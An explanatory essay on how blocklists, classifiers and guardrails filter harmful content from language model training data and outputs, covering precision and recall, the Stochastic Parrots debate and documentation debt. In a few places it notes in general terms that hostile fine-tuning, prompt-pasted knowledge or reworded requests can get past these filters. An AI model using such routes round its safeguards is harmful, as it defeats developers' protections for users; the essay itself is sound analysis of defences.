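# Filtering and Blocklists as Remedies for the Harms of Large Language Models

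## How language models are trained and where filters act

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, which contains slurs, pornography, home addresses and advice on making weapons. Developers who want to keep such material out of the model, or at least out of its answers, use filters, which are rules or programs that remove or block text. Filters can be applied to the text before the model learns from it, or to what passes between the finished model and its users.

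The simplest filter is a blocklist, a fixed list of words, names or web addresses. When an item on the list appears in a text, the filter removes the text, blocks it or passes it to a person for review. A classifier takes more work to build. It is a trained model, usually a small one, that gives each text a score, such as how likely the text is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, the score above which a text counts as harmful. How much either tool can help depends heavily on the stage at which it acts.

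### Learning to predict, then learning to answer

A language model first learns from a body of text called its pretraining corpus. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Beam, a model Reflection AI released in November 2026, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it.

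During training, the model processes a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program computes the loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the text is "the patient has a high fever", a model that gave "fever" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam has 501.3 billion parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were unique because the developers repeated the text they valued most.

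This procedure is the same for good and vile sentences. If the corpus contains many racist jokes, getting better at completing them lowers the loss. Filtering the corpus is appealing because removed text causes no adjustments to the model.

A freshly pretrained model does little but continue text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing a list of exam exercises. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text, teaches it to answer. Developers first train it on example conversations. Then they usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a judge (often another model) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reflection AI used both methods to train a separate copy of Beam to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and later transferred that copy's behaviour to the final model.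 The reinforcement learning made the copy 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests, in relative terms, and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. The transfer undid more than half of the gain and nearly all of the loss.

Fine-tuning changes which answers a model tends to give far more than it changes what the model knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from many earlier experiments that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it, and that a few steps of hostile fine-tuning tend to bring it back. They advocate filtering the corpus, but the experiments they rely on come from many groups.

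### Common Crawl

Many pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 so that researchers and small firms could work with data that only the big search companies had. It makes a new collection about once a month. Common Crawl put the collection for November 2026 at 2.2 billion pages. The whole archive holds more than 300 billion, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

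The archive is not a copy of the internet, according to its own staff, though people often describe it as one. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer about how the crawler picks its pages. Each web domain gets a score called harmonic centrality, based on how closely other domains link to it. Every other domain adds a full point if it links directly, half a point if the shortest route takes two links, and a third of a point if it takes three. The crawler is more likely to visit domains with higher scores, and it saves more of their pages. A small community whose sites attract few links will therefore barely appear in the archive, even before any filtering. The crawler also skips pages whose owners forbid it in a robots.txt file, the standard notice to such programs, which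 excludes most of Facebook and the New York Times. Pages behind a login are missing too. English makes up nearly half of a typical month's crawl.

Apart from fighting spam, Common Crawl deliberately leaves the cleaning of its collection to whoever trains a model. Someone who wants to measure hate speech in a particular country needs the hateful pages, and Common Crawl's director told Baack that "the pages we removed might be of value to downstream users".

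Developers have filtered Common Crawl's archive heavily. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). *What's in the Box?* (2021), an early examination of the archive, found several types of explicit and abusive content even after filtering. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. There is no equally firm figure for today because the largest companies run their own crawlers and only a few projects, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) classes as truly open-source, publish their training data along with the model.

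### Five places for a filter

Developers can first filter training data when they choose its sources. They can leave out whole sites with a blocklist of web addresses, which takes almost no computation because no program has to read the pages. The method is crude because it also removes all the harmless text on those sites and misses copies of the harmful text on other sites.

Next, a developer can remove individual documents. According to Baack, developers usually keep one language, drop pages with forbidden words in the address or text, drop pages that a classifier finds too unlike a reference such as Wikipedia, and delete duplicates. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a widely used dataset from 2019, was produced by such steps. For Beam, Reflection AI began with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion pages, which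 held 111 trillion tokens, excluding pages in other languages. Deleting near-duplicates reduced this to 52.7 trillion tokens, simple rules about features such as document length reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers reduced it to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the original 111 trillion.

Most of that effort went into finding well-written and informative text. For safety, Reflection AI also took out "not safe for work" material and removed or redacted personal data. It counts deleting duplicates as a protection too, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. The company describes all this in a single paragraph and does not report how much text the safety filters removed or how often they erred. It plans to use filters for individual harms in later models. The practice is therefore current, but there is little public evidence about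 it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists removing harmful content and dangerous knowledge among the ordinary uses of data filtering.

Filtering whole documents can discard useful text, though. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned some basic French from English pages that quoted occasional French sentences. Removing those pages to prevent this would have discarded a great deal of good English. Rathi and Radford therefore filter single tokens. Their classifier scores each token in context, since "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security. The training program can then handle flagged tokens by loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the token stays in the model's input, but the program computes no loss for it, so the model isn't trained to predict it. With removal, the program also replaces the token with a blank marker. Masking keeps the surrounding sentence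 intelligible, but the model may still learn something from the flagged words. Removal avoids that risk but leaves gaps in the text.

If a corpus filter misses harmful text, training on that text changes the model's parameters, and no later filter can undo the change. Removing text wrongly is easier to fix, because the developer can train the model further on that text, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this would take fairly little compute. A corpus filter also cannot stop a user from pasting the missing knowledge into a prompt. Rathi and Radford cite experiments by O'Brien and colleagues (2025) in which document filtering failed against such attacks.

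The remaining two places where a filter can act are on the prompt, before the model receives it, and on the answer, before the user sees it. A classifier used at either point is called a guardrail, and a blocklist can be used there too. Checking the prompt saves the computation needed to produce an answer, but an innocent-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer, which only a check on the answer will catch. Developers can correct a guardrail without retraining the model. But the guardrail leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, so all of it remains available to a user who finds a wording the guardrail misses. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can also leave the guardrail out.

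### Precision, recall and the threshold

A filter can err by letting harmful text through or by flagging harmless text, and a single accuracy figure hides which of the two it does. Recall is the share of harmful texts that get flagged. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. If TP is the number of harmful texts that the filter flags, FN the number of harmful texts that it misses and FP the number of harmless texts that it flags, then

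recall = TP / (TP + FN)  and  precision = TP / (TP + FP).

If a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 harmful ones, a filter that catches 98% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 980 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones. Only 980 of the 10,970 flagged documents are harmful, a precision of about 9%. The filter therefore removes about ten harmless documents for every harmful one, even though it classifies at least 98% of each kind correctly.

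The reason is that harmful documents are rare in this corpus. If the same filter were run on a million documents of which 100,000 were harmful, it would flag 98,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless ones, a precision of 92%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test documents were harmful.

The developer can adjust a classifier's threshold. The table below shows four settings for the original million documents. The second row is the filter from the example, and the other rows are invented to show the pattern.

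| Threshold | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 999 | 1 | 99,900 | 99.9% | 1% |
| Low | 980 | 20 | 9,990 | 98% | 9% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 80% | 44% |
| Very high | 500 | 500 | 100 | 50% | 83% |

Raising the threshold can only lower recall, and it usually raises precision. A plain blocklist has no threshold, since a word is either in the text or not. Its owner can adjust it only by lengthening or shortening the list.

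Rathi and Radford measured how filtering out one subject affects a model's knowledge of a related one. They chose medicine as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge and tried thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, training a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the corpus. Stricter filtering weakened the model's grasp of medical text further, but also its grasp of biology, which they had wanted to preserve. For the same damage to medicine, filtering tokens damaged biology less than filtering documents did.

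A filter can achieve high precision on a rare target when the target is easy to recognise. Reflection AI converted PDF files to text with software that sometimes got stuck and repeated itself, so it built a detector for the spoiled pages. The detector reached 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall, and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages. These figures imply that roughly one page in 200 was spoiled. If the detector had flagged 1% of clean pages, its precision would have been about a third. A random sample would have contained too few spoiled pages to measure recall well, so the company oversampled suspicious pages and corrected for this in its calculation. Anyone who tests a filter on rare harms has the same sampling problem, and demeaning text is much harder to recognise than repeated text.

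How much a false alarm matters depends on where the filter is applied. If the filter from the example checked prompts, it would turn away 9,990 innocent requests to stop 980 harmful ones, and users would notice. Applied to documents before training, it would wrongly remove 9,990 of them, or 1% of the corpus. A developer with trillions of tokens can spare that much if the removed documents are a random sample, but they may not be. Reflection AI tested a widely used set of quality rules on the mathematics, science and code pages it had selected for Beam, and found that the rules would have discarded 80 to 88% of the text in each subject.

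## The harms attributed to language models and where each comes from

Whether a filter is worth the good text it removes depends on what harm the bad text would have done. Much of the debate about that harm goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big and listed the damage they might do. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute over the paper ended her time there in December 2020. The other two named authors are Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

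### The harms in the 2021 paper

Bender and colleagues trace most of the harms to the training text. They describe a continuum of biased language that runs from slurs, through contested terms such as "illegals" for undocumented immigrants, to phrasing that many readers would not notice, such as "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men. A word list can catch slurs but not a sentence that calls a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", because "tantrum" is harmless in other contexts.

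A model trained on text that contains stereotypes will reproduce them. A stereotype may hurt the people it describes when they read it, and it may confirm other readers' prejudices and lead them to discriminate. Overtly abusive text does the same harm more acutely, and the models of the time could produce it even from inoffensive prompts. Some of the output also ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next model.

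The paper also asks whose text the web mostly holds. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. Harassment makes large platforms less welcoming to some groups, and Common Crawl tends to miss the smaller, little-linked sites where they gather instead. Geography adds to the skew. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the United States hosts 51.3% of the pages in C4, while Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosts 0.03% as many as the United States. (Server location is a rough guide, since many sites rent space abroad.)

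Bender and colleagues conclude from this that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training text than in public opinion. They don't measure this directly. The surveys show who writes, which is weaker evidence of what the text contains.

Another group of harms comes from fluency. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance) because, it argues, the model strings words together according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers still take fluent text as someone's attempt to tell them something, though no one meant anything by it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew. People can also use fluent output without caring whether it is true. Two researchers got GPT-3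 to write as a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such posts to make a recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people.

The paper lists environmental harm first. It cites a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, redid the calculation with the hardware, data centre and search procedure that Google had actually used. Their figure was about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times smaller.

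They estimate emissions by multiplying the hours of training by the number of processors, the average power of each and a factor for the data centre's overhead, then multiplying the resulting energy by the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour. Eight processors drawing 296 watts each for 3.5 days, with an overhead factor of 1.59, use 316 kilowatt-hours. At the American average of 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 136 kg. Training an improved model on Google's own chips in Iowa emitted 2.4 kg, after counting the clean power Google buys.

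Strubell later objected that revisiting an old estimate distracts from newer ones and from the far larger models now in use. Patterson and colleagues still endorse her call for developers to report the resources they use in training. They also note that most companies use more energy running a model than training it. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reported that good practice cut emissions 65-fold within two years. That figure applies to a single model of a given quality, and total emissions also depend on how many models developers train and how large they make them.

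### Private data, false statements and dangerous help

Leaking private data is one of the harms that the 2021 paper treats briefly and that have become more prominent since. A model with very many parameters can fit its training text so closely that the right prompt makes it output a passage from that text, including somebody's personal details. In an extraction experiment cited in the paper, larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones. Bender and colleagues add that a leak is still a concern if the details were already public, because the model gives strangers another way to find them.

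A language model can repeat a falsehood from its corpus. It can also produce one after training on text that is entirely true, because the pretraining loss depends on how probable the next word was, and a wrong date in a biography can be as probable as the right one. The 2021 paper reprints GPT-3's account of a Russian mercenary leader, which includes years, posts and battalions, and a reader can't tell from the wording which details to trust.

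The paper mentions "dangerous knowledge" in only one sentence, using tax avoidance as its example. It supposes that users would treat the output only as clues for their own searches. Bender (2025) listed neither weapons nor cyberattacks when summarising the paper's risks in a lecture. Developers now worry that a model could give working help with either. A filter can look for obvious sources of such help, such as a manual for making a weapon. But a capable model may also be able to work out an answer from ordinary chemistry textbooks, and the understanding of software that lets it repair a security flaw can also let it exploit one.

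### Representational and allocational harm

Researchers often divide harms to groups into two kinds, following 2017 work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. A system does representational harm when it depicts a group in a demeaning way or leaves it out. It does allocational harm when it gives a group less of some good or service.

Suppose someone tells a model that an Arab woman was taking classes with a Jewish woman and asks which was a bad driver. Nothing in the question supports either answer. A model that picks the Arab woman more often than chance causes representational harm. A translation system causes allocational harm if it works badly for speakers of a dialect because its training text contained little of that dialect. Those speakers get worse service than other users, even if the translations never contain anything insulting about them.

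Allocational harm is often hard to see. Bender and colleagues point to language models used in larger systems that classify text. If such a system sorted job applications, a bias in the model could lower some applicants' chances, and neither the employer nor the applicants would read a biased sentence.

A filter can reduce one kind of harm while causing another. Deleting pages that contain slurs removes demeaning text, but it may also remove pages written by the people those slurs target. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that C4's blocklist removed such pages, and it classifies the loss as allocational harm.

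### How associations between words become a model's bias

The training procedure explains why a model takes on the leanings of its corpus. Suppose the corpus continues the words "The nurse said that" with "she" nine times out of ten and with "he" once. If the model gives "she" the probability p and "he" the probability 1 − p, its average loss on that word is

−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

This loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it equals 0.33. A model that treated the two words as equally likely would have a loss of 0.69, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. The output can be even more lopsided than the text, because if the software always chooses the most likely word, the model will write "she" every time.

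A model uses the same parameters for every sentence, so what it learns from the words that usually surround a group's name can affect its answer to a question about that group that never appeared in the corpus. This can happen even if no single sentence in the corpus is prejudiced, and each article might be accurate and even sympathetic. One study that Bender and colleagues cite found that texts discussing mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often, and that Google's model BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

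*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* looked for this link between text and model in C4. The paper first tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of T5, which Google pretrained on C4. The test used 294,000 questions like the one about the two women, covering 15 ethnicities. Each question was paired with one that asked about something good instead of something bad. An ethnicity's score was the percentage of times the model's choice favoured it, so with no bias every group would score 50%. "Jewish" scored highest at 67.1%, "Arab" scored 37.0%, and only "African" was lower, at 36.6%.

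Next they searched C4 for paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab". They chose these terms because both were near the extremes and easy to search for, whereas a search for "African" also finds "African-American". In those paragraphs they counted words from a list of positive and negative terms. Of the 3.4 million such words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% of the 1.2 million near "Arab". The corpus was therefore biased in the same direction as the model.

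The size of the gap depends heavily on the word list. The 7.5-point difference comes from a list built from the usage of many Reddit communities, which the authors consider the most robust. A widely used general list gave 2.0 points, and a short one based on the test questions gave 1.4. The source of the text matters too:

| Text searched | Positive words near "Jewish" | Positive words near "Arab" | Gap in points |
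|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| New York Times pages in C4 | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 |
| Al Jazeera pages in C4 | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 |

The figures for the two news sites are based on only a few thousand words each. Al Jazeera's pages show no real gap between the two groups, but the words near both names are far more negative than in C4 as a whole. A developer who chose sources for their even treatment of the two groups might therefore get a corpus with more negative language about both. Counting negative words is also a poor way to measure attitudes, since a compassionate report on the bombing of an Arab town would be full of them.

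The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link. They compared the corpus and the model on only one pair of groups, and UnifiedQA's fine-tuning on other text may also have contributed. Establishing causation would require training models on versions of the corpus that differed only in these associations.

UnifiedQA dates from 2020, before developers routinely fine-tuned chatbots to avoid biased answers, so its percentages do not measure the bias of a model in use in 2026. Newer tests have a problem that Bender and colleagues described in 2021, which is that the tester must decide in advance which groups to ask about. Most of the tests they reviewed started from categories that American law protects, such as race and gender, so a model could do well on all of them and still show bias about caste.

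### Objections to the 2021 paper

The first public objection came from Google. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI division, told colleagues that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft, which had 128 references, mentioned some of that work but argued that it had not gone far enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references. Patterson's recalculation gives some support to Dean's point about energy, but an inflated emissions estimate doesn't affect the paper's claims about bias.

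Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with most of that paper but objected to its focus on model size. He argued that a small model trained on the same text would also be racist and sexist, and that some large models need less computation than smaller ones. He added that asking whether models are too big might persuade people that small ones are safe. Gebru answered that the paper counted the size of the training data as part of the size of the model. Goldberg replied that the paper still showed only that more data does not guarantee diversity or quality, not that more data does harm.

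He seems to be right about bias. But he goes too far in saying that none of the paper's concerns is about model size, since private data gets easier to extract as models grow. The amount of data also matters, because developers who collect more than they can describe accumulate what the paper calls documentation debt.

Goldberg also read the paper as demanding that no model should produce slurs or biased phrasing, and called this a one-sided political view. He pointed out that a model that had never encountered a slur could not recognise one, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. Novelists use offensive language, and scholars who study a society through its texts need a model that reflects that society's prejudices. He preferred to set restrictions separately for each application. Several readers replied that the paper describes what may happen if someone publishes a model's output,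 rather than setting rules for every model. Goldberg then added a note saying that he did not object to that reading.

One of those readers, drawing on a remark by Bender, also questioned whether text from the web reflects how people use language. This is a serious problem for Goldberg's alternative, because the way Common Crawl selects pages means that a developer who removes nothing still gets a skewed sample.

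Experiments have most directly challenged the claim that models have no access to meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to several models in plain English, without giving examples. They chose rules whose correct results would be unlikely in ordinary text, so that a model relying on familiar word patterns would get them wrong. They collected 50 answers per rule from each of five set-ups, none among the strongest systems of 2026. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. The researchers take this as evidence against the strong form of the parrot claim, but do not claim that models understand as people do.

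*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) also notes that models can use made-up words whose definitions appear only in the prompt. *Polly Wants a Better Argument* returns to a thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two islands. Bender and Koller held that something that learned only from such messages could not explain how to build a coconut catapult. Some models trained only on text can now give such instructions.

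The parrot view still has defenders. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that understanding language requires a prior understanding of the world, which a system cannot get from reading alone. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects such demands, arguing that they come from particular linguistic theories.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay, separates seven claims that people make under the parrot label. It treats the claim that models merely chain words by their frequencies as refuted. The claim about accountability survives, because it concerns whether anyone answers for what a model writes, and greater ability does not change that. The harm that the 2021 paper attributes to misplaced trust depends only on the accountability claim, since a patient who acts on a false medical answer is harmed whether or not the model understood the question.

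### Sorting the harms by source

The source of a harm matters for filtering because a filter can act only on text that exists and it can recognise. The table leaves out energy use, which comes from computation, although a smaller corpus takes less energy to train on. False statements and dangerous help each appear more than once because they have more than one source.

| Source of the harm | Examples | What a filter could reach in principle |
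|---|---|---|
| Present in the text | Slurs and abuse, stated stereotypes, copied falsehoods, personal details, instructions for weapons or cyberattacks | All of it, if the filter recognised every instance. Slurs and phone numbers are fairly easy to find; a demeaning use of "tantrum" is very hard. |
| Caused by missing text | Dominant views crowding out others, poor service for speakers of little-recorded dialects | None of it, since a filter only takes text away and may widen the gap. Relaxing a filter restores what it removed; developers must collect the rest. |
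| Inferred from harmless text | Linking mental illness with violence, false statements assembled from true ones, dangerous help worked out from ordinary science and code | Before training, only by removing useful text as well. A guardrail could block the resulting answers where it recognised them. |
| Arising in use | Mistranslations taken at face value, mass-produced propaganda, trust in answers that nobody vouches for | Almost nothing before training. A guardrail could stop requests and answers that look harmful, but not innocent-looking text that someone misreads or misuses. |

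## Documentation debt: datasets too large to describe

Finding out whether a model's prejudice comes from abusive forums, missing text or harmless articles requires knowing what was in the training text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* could compare UnifiedQA's answers with C4 because outsiders can rebuild that corpus from public pages. For most models no outsider can make such a comparison, and in some cases the developer may not be able to either. Bender and colleagues call the developer's predicament documentation debt, which arises when "the datasets are both undocumented and too large to document post hoc".

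### What the debt consists of

A dataset carries documentation debt only if it is both undocumented and too large to document afterward. A student can read 2,000 undocumented product reviews in a week and write the missing notes. C4 has 364,868,892 documents, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a project that measured several large corpora. One person reading one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,000 years to finish it. A developer can still avoid the debt on a corpus that large by keeping notes while assembling it.

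The word "debt" comes from software. Programmers incur technical debt when they take a shortcut that creates extra work later, and other researchers had already applied "documentation debt" to code that lacks notes. A patient engineer can still work out what such code does, because the file contains all the instructions. But a scraped web page doesn't show why a developer kept it, and it often contains nothing about its writer. Some missing documentation for datasets may therefore be impossible to recover.

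Secrecy is a different problem, since a developer with excellent records can refuse to publish them. A court order could quickly end that refusal, but it would get little from a developer that never kept records. Outsiders can't easily tell which problem they face, and C4 involved some of both. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr reports a 2022 interview with one of C4's creators. Google's lawyers would not let the team release the dataset, so the engineers released code that rebuilds it. But none of the nine engineers was "the dataset person", and the creator described the result as "haphazardly stitched together".

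Documentation debt is also distinct from bias. Recording that young men wrote most of a corpus does not make it more balanced, and an undocumented corpus might be well balanced, though nobody would know.

Bender and colleagues object to undocumented data because it "perpetuates harm without recourse". Suppose a chatbot tells people that a particular doctor has lost her licence. With a record of its sources, the developer might find the page the claim came from and delete it, along with any copies, before training the next model. The doctor would also know which website to ask for a correction. Without a record, the developer can block the answer but can't tell whether the model copied the claim or made it up, and the next model may repeat it. The paper says only that documentation allows "potential accountability", which seems right, since someone must still read the record and have the power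 to act on it.

The paper proposes budgeting for documentation when planning a dataset, and collecting only as much text as can be documented thoroughly within that budget. It cites archivists as an example of how much effort collecting can deserve. It also recommends choosing what goes into a corpus over gathering everything and removing unwanted text afterwards.

The rule's strictness depends on what "thoroughly" means. If it means that a person looks at every page, nobody could have trained GPT-3 under the rule. Ten readers could cover 1.2 million pages in a year, which is a third of one percent of C4. If it means describing the corpus well as a whole, the rule may hardly limit anyone.

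### Datasheets and data statements

In 2018, three years before the parrots paper, some of the same people helped propose two formats for such a description. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset records why its makers built it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suited to. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts over fifty questions in the format. Some concern preprocessing, where a filter would be recorded.

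Data statements, which Bender proposed with Batya Friedman, are specific to language data. They record which variety of a language the texts are in and who the speakers are. "Nigerian English written by university students" would be a much better entry than "English". A developer who reads the statement can guess which people a system trained on the data will serve badly.

A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, so it has the same fifty-odd questions whether the dataset contains a thousand pages or a billion. This weakens the argument that some datasets are too large to describe. Questions about motive, collection and filtering become only slightly harder as the dataset grows, provided somebody answers them while they still remember. Questions about the people who wrote the text are much harder, because few web pages give the writer's age or dialect, so even careful collectors could not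 have recorded these details for most pages.

Even small datasets take work to document. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets, which cover incomes, credit and criminal defendants. The researchers found they could not write datasheets for many more with limited resources, so they devised a shorter format, the data brief. All three datasets are tiny compared with C4, so the obstacle was the labour each datasheet took.

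A datasheet written after a dataset is finished may also leave out how its developers made their decisions. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that developers build datasets by trial and error, but the documentation then presents a tidy sequence of steps, as if no one could have decided otherwise. The C4 interview supports this. A datasheet could record in one line that the team used a public blocklist. It would probably not record that Google would not let the engineers release their own exclusion list, or that they preferred to let someone else define harmful text. Orr learned both facts by asking, and no search of the finished corpus could have revealed them.

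### Filters that leave no record

An unrecorded filter adds to documentation debt because the corpus doesn't show what was removed. Suppose a corpus contains hardly any pages in Scots. Few people may have written any, the crawler may have missed them, or a language filter may have removed them as bad English. The finished corpus looks the same in each case, but relaxing a filter would bring the pages back only in the last.

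GPT-3 is the 2021 paper's main example. OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the Common Crawl pages that most resembled GPT-2's training text, Wikipedia and a collection of books. The classifier reportedly worked well at removing unintelligible pages. As Bender and colleagues point out, nobody had measured what else it removed, and outsiders couldn't, because OpenAI had not published the corpus. Reddit users had in effect chosen GPT-2's training text, so the filter may have favored pages that suited their tastes.

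Outsiders have the code, blocklist and Common Crawl archive used to make C4, so they can rerun the procedure without the blocklist and look at the pages it removed. This is how the audit of C4 identified whose writing the blocklist had removed.

A developer could prevent this part of the debt with a short record: the exact version of the list or classifier, the threshold, the number of documents that each step removed, and a random sample of those documents. The sample need not be large. If an auditor checks 1,000 removed pages and finds that a share p of them are harmless, the 95% margin of error on that share is about

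1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 1,000).

This is at most 3.1 percentage points and stays practically the same whether the filter removed a million pages or a billion. Reflection AI published such counts only for Beam's quality filters.

### Searching and labelling a whole corpus

Large corpora can now be documented after they are built, despite earlier claims that this was impossible. *What's In My Big Data?* provides an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index of a book. A researcher can use it to count the documents that mention both "Nigeria" and "scam" without rereading the corpus. Simple counts also turn up surprises. In the Pile, a widely used public corpus of 211 million documents, the longest document has 28 million tokens and the shortest has none.

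Infini-gram, a search engine from 2024, instead uses a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the text. This allows it to count phrases of any length. Either kind of index finds only what someone thinks to search for, so it won't turn up slurs the researcher doesn't already know.

Labelling every page avoids that problem. For Essential-Web, a 2025 corpus of 24 trillion tokens, a small language model labelled each document by subject, type, quality and other attributes. WebOrganizer, from the same year, sorts web pages by topic and format, such as news article or tutorial.

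This kind of work may need less computing power than expected. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of how African American Language appears in 12 open corpora, labelled over 16 terabytes of compressed records using 20 processor cores. It covered only publicly available data and left out parts of two corpora, the Pile and RedPajama, because of copyright restrictions.

So size no longer prevents anyone from describing the words, subjects and websites in a corpus they can obtain. Whether a dataset is too large to describe depends at least as much on the tools available as on the dataset, although the 2021 definition treats "too large" as a property of the dataset.

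However, the labels contain mistakes, and a label for a rare kind of text can have the same low precision as a filter for a rare harm. A correct label can also leave out what matters most, such as whether medical advice is sound, who wrote it and whether they agreed to its use. Labels on the pages that remain after filtering also provide no information about the pages that were removed.

A count over the corpus may also differ from what the model trained on, since developers repeat some texts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) notes that the usual search tools can't give accurate counts for a model partway through its training. The researchers therefore searched the training batches of OLMo, an open model. These batches are the successive portions of text it learned from. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms and counted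 each time two related terms, such as a country and its capital, appeared in the same stretch of text. Once the terms of a relation had appeared together often enough, the model reliably represented that relation in a simple, linear form. Documentation is meant to let researchers do this sort of tracing, from something inside a model back to the frequency of particular words in its training text.

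They could do it because OLMo's corpus, Dolma, is public. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released it with a datasheet and the software that filtered it. Dolma is evidence for the proposed remedy, because it shows that a developer can budget for documentation and still collect trillions of tokens. It doesn't refute the claim about documenting a corpus afterwards, since its makers kept records as they went.

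Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models released as open and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Even *What's In My Big Data?* studied a substitute for GPT-2's corpus, because the original is private. Secrecy is therefore the immediate obstacle for most leading models, and nobody outside the companies knows how large their documentation debt is.

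### Disclosure laws and scores in 2026

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) attributes this partly to academics who campaigned for data to carry labels like the nutrition facts on food. The table shows what the two main laws and the best-known voluntary index cover about filters.

| Scheme | Who falls under it | What it covers about filters |
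|---|---|---|
| The EU's template for training summaries | Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market | A general description of measures against illegal content, such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 13 companies, with no legal duty | The methods of processing data, the purpose of each and how the company carries it out |

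A developer can satisfy any of them without publishing how much text its filters removed, or a sample of it.

The EU's rule comes from the AI Act. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) limits its question about filters to content that is illegal under EU law, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copyrighted work. The question does not cover data selection, for example to make a model more capable, and the template protects trade secrets. A provider could apparently delete every page containing a slur without mentioning it in its answer, since most such pages are legal. A provider that trained on only part of a large public dataset must describe generally how it chose that part, which might reveal some filters.

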